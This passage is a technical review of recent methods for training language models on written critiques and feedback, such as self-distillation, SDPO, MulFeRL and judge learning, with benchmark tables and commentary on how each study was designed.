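| Imitate the revision | Revision | No |
| Prefer the revision to the draft | Revision and draft | Only the draft |
| Rescore the draft with a self-teacher | Draft | Yes |

Only the self-teacher method is fully on-policy, and only if the drafts are recent. But it can correct the model only in situations that the drafts reach. After reading "February has 28 days, so the answer is", the self-teacher may also predict "3", because that follows from the mistake.

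### Correcting for the critique in the prompt

The policy writes the revision itself, but with help. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, analyse what this means for training. Let x₀ be the original prompt and x₁ the prompt with the draft and critique added. The revision y₁ comes from π(·|x₁), but users will see responses from π(·|x₀). Importance weighting corrects for the difference by multiplying each revision's contribution to the update by

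w = π(y₁|x₀) / π(y₁|x₁).

With these weights, revisions give the correct average gradient for the unaided policy.

The correction also removes much of the extra training signal for responses that the policy rarely writes without a critique. Suppose the policy writes the only correct response 80% of the time with the critique and 1% of the time without it. Each correct revision then gets a weight of 0.01/0.80, or one eightieth of its uncorrected weight. Training still benefits from seeing correct responses more often, but on average the policy improves no faster than it would with unaided samples.

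Like the exact correction that WPO avoids, these weights are unstable for long responses. If the log ratios for individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1,000 weighted revisions of 200 tokens each are about as informative as 135 unweighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they are less informative than a single unweighted revision.

Clipping the weights limits this noise but introduces some bias. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and the final results were better when they dropped the weights altogether. The update then treats the revision as if the policy had written it unaided. They consider the resulting bias mild compared with the noise. The example suggests the bias may even be useful, because it gives full weight to good responses that are still rare.

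### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

The usual baseline in this work is GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

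Song and colleagues use critiques to learn more from such failures. In their self-distillation method, the policy writes a draft, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then changes the revision's probability under the original prompt in proportion to its advantage. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight in a group will be correct about 66% of the time, and subtracting their average reward would then leave every advantage at zero. The team therefore subtracts the average reward of the drafts, so a correct revision has a positive advantage when most drafts fail.

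Feedback modelling trains the policy to predict the critique from the prompt and the response, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first attempt and the revision. A policy that solves a puzzle once in 1,000 tries rarely receives a reward, but it can learn from the critique of every failed draft.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. The table gives results for first attempts, which the policy made without any critique. Multi-turn GRPO also used the critiques in training, but it simply rewarded both attempts.

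| Task | Before training | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
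| LitBench, story writing, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Multi-turn GRPO is the fairer baseline, because ordinary GRPO didn't use the larger model. The new methods beat multi-turn GRPO on every task in the table, but by much less on mathematics than on two of the three puzzles. The training and test puzzles were similar, whereas the training and test mathematics problems came from different sources.

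Replacing the critique with a sentence that only marked the policy's answer as correct or incorrect gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. Imitating only the correct revisions also did worse than the full self-distillation method, which lowers the probability of bad revisions too. This fits earlier evidence from Tajwar and colleagues that negative gradients help.

### Self-distillation policy optimization

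Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a self-teacher to rescore drafts. Their method, SDPO, samples a response from the current policy and gets feedback f on it, such as an error message from a program. The advantage of each possible next token v is

A(v) = log[π(v | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(v | x, earlier tokens)].

In the leap-year example, "28" has an advantage of log(0.10/0.80), about −2.1, and "29" has an advantage of log(0.85/0.15), about 1.7. SDPO can therefore raise the probability of "29" even though the draft doesn't contain it. GRPO would give every token in the draft the same negative advantage.

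The basic loss is the KL divergence of the policy from the self-teacher, summed over the tokens of the draft. The gradient doesn't pass through the self-teacher, because training could then reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore feedback. For stability, the self-teacher is a slowly updated average of recent policies or a mixture of the current and initial models. SDPO computes the token probabilities one more time but needs no extra generation.

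On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. The feedback listed errors and failed tests, like the feedback on programming websites.

SDPO can also work when the only signal is whether an answer is correct. If another response in the group succeeds, the self-teacher receives it as a worked solution. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on four sciences and tool use, and report an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of this gain came from chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. Over the eight combinations of model and task outside chemistry, SDPO averaged 67.4% and GRPO 67.1%.

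The GRPO baseline took four training steps on each batch of samples, while SDPO took one. GRPO limited to one step did worse than SDPO on all ten combinations. SDPO therefore made better use of fresh samples, but GRPO made up much of the difference by reusing its samples. Tajwar and colleagues had found such reuse fairly harmless when an algorithm limits the influence of old data.

Feedback is particularly useful before a model has solved a question for the first time. GRPO can't start learning on a question until one attempt succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO separately to individual programming questions that the starting model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a conversation about the errors needed.

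### A direct comparison on mathematics

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 mathematics problems. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and three tests of science and general reasoning.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 |
| Imitating the policy's own correct responses | 32.1 |
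| Imitating revisions based on critiques | 33.6 |
| SDPO | 38.8 |
| Feedback modelling | 39.1 |
| GRPO | 39.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, which adds critique-based revisions to GRPO | 42.8 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 |

MulFeRL obtains a critique only when every response in a group fails. The policy then writes a new group with the critique in its reasoning. If only some of the new responses are correct, MulFeRL applies GRPO to the new group. If all are correct, it uses a contrastive loss similar to DPO, with the new responses as chosen and the failed ones as rejected. If all fail again, it obtains another critique and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The policy learns only when an automatic check confirms that a response is correct, so a misleading critique wastes computation but doesn't directly become a training target.

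The contrastive loss calculates the probability of each response under the prompt that produced it. When the first critique succeeds, the loss lowers the probability of the failed drafts under the original prompt, which directly affects unaided first attempts. But it raises the probability of the correct responses only with the critique in the prompt, so it can make them more likely in unaided attempts only indirectly, through the model's shared parameters. The average scores above don't separate these two effects.

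Neither SDPO nor feedback modelling beat GRPO here, although both had done so in the papers that introduced them. Li and colleagues suggest that matching a self-teacher can suppress the expressions of doubt and self-correction that help a model reason. Their SDPO baseline may also differ from the original, because they describe SDPO as training on responses written with feedback, whereas Hübotter and colleagues use the feedback to rescore unaided drafts. New methods also often receive more tuning than their baselines. The advantage of self-teachers over GRPO therefore depends on the task and the implementation.

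### Critiques that follow the draft

A self-teacher's scores depend on the context it is given. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with two kinds of context. One was a reference solution to the problem, and the other was a step-aligned critique. To write the critique, QwQ-32B copied the correct steps of the draft, replaced the first wrong step and completed the solution in the same style.

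The team generated 12 answers to each test problem. The table shows the share of answers that were correct, the share of problems whose most common answer was correct, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Self-teacher with reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
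| Self-teacher with step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Step-aligned critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points in average accuracy, but this compares the best checkpoint of each run, and Kara and Ersoy chose those checkpoints using the same 30 problems on which they report the results. By the end of training, the gap was only about 8 points. They trained on just 282 problems and tested on 30, so the difference between 90.00% and 86.67% is a single problem. The critic was also given the reference solution, so the self-teacher indirectly received the correct answer, while GRPO used only whether its answers were right.

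Comparing reference solutions with step-aligned critiques as context is more informative, since both draw on a correct solution. When a reference solution uses different notation or a different method from the draft, the self-teacher lowers the probability of many tokens in the draft, even if every step is correct. With a step-aligned critique, the negative scores cluster around the error, and the correct steps before it receive positive scores.

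Small changes to the critique could undo this benefit. When the critic only confirmed that the draft was correct, without copying it, the self-teacher still preferred other wordings. When the critic copied the wrong step and then corrected it, the self-teacher raised the probability of the wrong step. Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to continue a passage as it appeared earlier in the prompt. The critic should therefore copy the draft up to the error and leave out the wrong step.

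The method saves some computation because it needs one response per problem, while GRPO needed eight. But a large model must write a new critique for every response, whereas a developer can reuse a reference solution throughout training.

### Predicting when a self-teacher will help

A self-teacher can help only if the extra context improves its answers, which a developer can check before training. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) measured how much six types of context improved a model's accuracy on programming problems. These included error messages, general advice and a solution from another response. They then trained Qwen3-8B with each type for 50 steps.

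The initial gap in accuracy between the model and its self-teacher explained 95% of the variation in the gains from training. For Qwen3-8B, the fitted line predicts a gain of about 15 points from an initial gap of 10 points. The gain can exceed the initial gap because the self-teacher also improves during training. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the same gap predicts a gain of only about 7 points. He and colleagues report an even closer fit for Olmo, but their statistics imply that the line was fitted to only three data points.

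A developer can use the initial gap to rank contexts with little compute, but needs some completed training runs to predict the size of the gain. The relationship also held across four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All the experiments used LiveCodeBench, where tests can measure accuracy, and the researchers haven't shown that the relationship holds for judgements about style or helpfulness.

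### Learning without losing earlier abilities

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, examined how self-teachers affect a model's other abilities. They ran 1,200 experiments with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, varying the source of the training responses, whether the self-teacher changed during training, and the direction of the KL divergence. The self-teacher's context was a reference answer, so these results apply only indirectly to self-teachers given critiques.

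Some tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. In one, the model had to do arithmetic in base nine without being told to. On these tasks, accuracy rose by a median of 8 points more when the self-teacher wrote the responses than when the policy did. In the arithmetic task, an unaided policy keeps working in base ten, so if it writes the response, the self-teacher can only correct text that is already wrong. When the self-teacher writes the response, it demonstrates the right approach from the beginning. On ordinary tasks, the source of the responses made little difference.

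The source of the responses barely affected forgetting either, with a median difference of less than one point. This may still be consistent with the evidence that fresh on-policy samples protect earlier abilities. A self-teacher is the same model with extra context, so its responses are probably closer to the policy's usual text than another model's. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers reached the highest accuracy on most tasks, but it usually lost 3 to 21 more points on general benchmarks. Most versions of self-distillation caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning did for the same gain on the new task.

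On Qwen, moving the self-teacher up to 10% of the way towards the policy after each step worked better than leaving it fixed. When it moved 25% of the way, accuracy on every task fell to or below its starting level in the setting where the self-teacher wrote the responses and training used forward KL. A self-teacher that follows the policy too closely also learns the policy's mistakes. The best rate depends on the task and the model, which may explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether to update the self-teacher.

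### Open-ended tasks

An automatic check can expose a bad critique in programming or mathematics, but no such check exists for a short story, so the policy may just learn the critic's preferences. In the writing experiments by Song and colleagues, a policy trained on LitBench also improved on the wider range of tasks in WritingBench, but language models scored the results.

Ye and Benton use written feedback to improve the judge instead of the response. The policy trains against a weak judge for a while, then an expert writes detailed assessments of the policy's latest responses. The judge learns from these assessments, and the policy continues training. This keeps both the responses and the labels up to date. Singhal and colleagues also collected fresh labels in D2PO.

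The researchers used stronger language models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for AI alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, the weak judge was a copy of the policy's starting model. As an upper limit, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table shows how much of the improvement from this direct training each method achieved and how many times fewer assessments it needed.

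| How the judge learns | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guide based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer assessments | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more assessments | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The written feedback made the judge much more robust. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to overoptimization within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. With a smaller budget, training on the written feedback alone worked as well as training on both. In the feedback-only version, the judge assessed responses with the expert's feedback in its prompt, then learned to produce similar assessments without it.

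These experiments cover two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The expert that wrote the feedback also measured the final quality, so the results show that a judge can learn an expert's preferences efficiently, but not that human readers would share those preferences. Scheurer and colleagues asked people to rate their model's responses, but only on 100 posts. The evidence for training on critiques is therefore weaker for open-ended tasks than for programming or mathematics.

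### Refining the prompt

A developer can also use feedback to improve the policy's prompt. A language model reads critiques of several responses, identifies common problems and rewrites the prompt. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but, unlike refining a single response, can help with every later request of the same kind.

Ye and Benton tested this with GEPA, a prompt-optimisation method, using hundreds to thousands of expert assessments. Qwen3-8B's stories did not improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5's research plans achieved 25% of the possible improvement. Haiku's plans achieved more, 39%, with the unimproved weak judge.

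Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent, another method that refines text without changing weights, using critiques and pairwise comparisons. Its accuracy on Knights and Knaves was 5.5%, slightly below the starting model's 5.8%. It scored 8.25 out of 10 on LitBench, well above GRPO's 6.83, but 5.30 on WritingBench, below the starting model's 5.71. Better instructions can evidently bring out a writing style the model already has, but they may not transfer to other tasks, and they did not teach this model to solve Knights and Knaves puzzles.

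Developers can combine refined prompts with training. He and colleagues describe on-policy context distillation, in which the self-teacher receives an optimised prompt and the policy learns to behave as if it had received it too. The policy then no longer needs the longer instructions with every request. Developers can use the researchers' test of the initial accuracy gap to check, with little compute, whether a refined prompt is worth training on.
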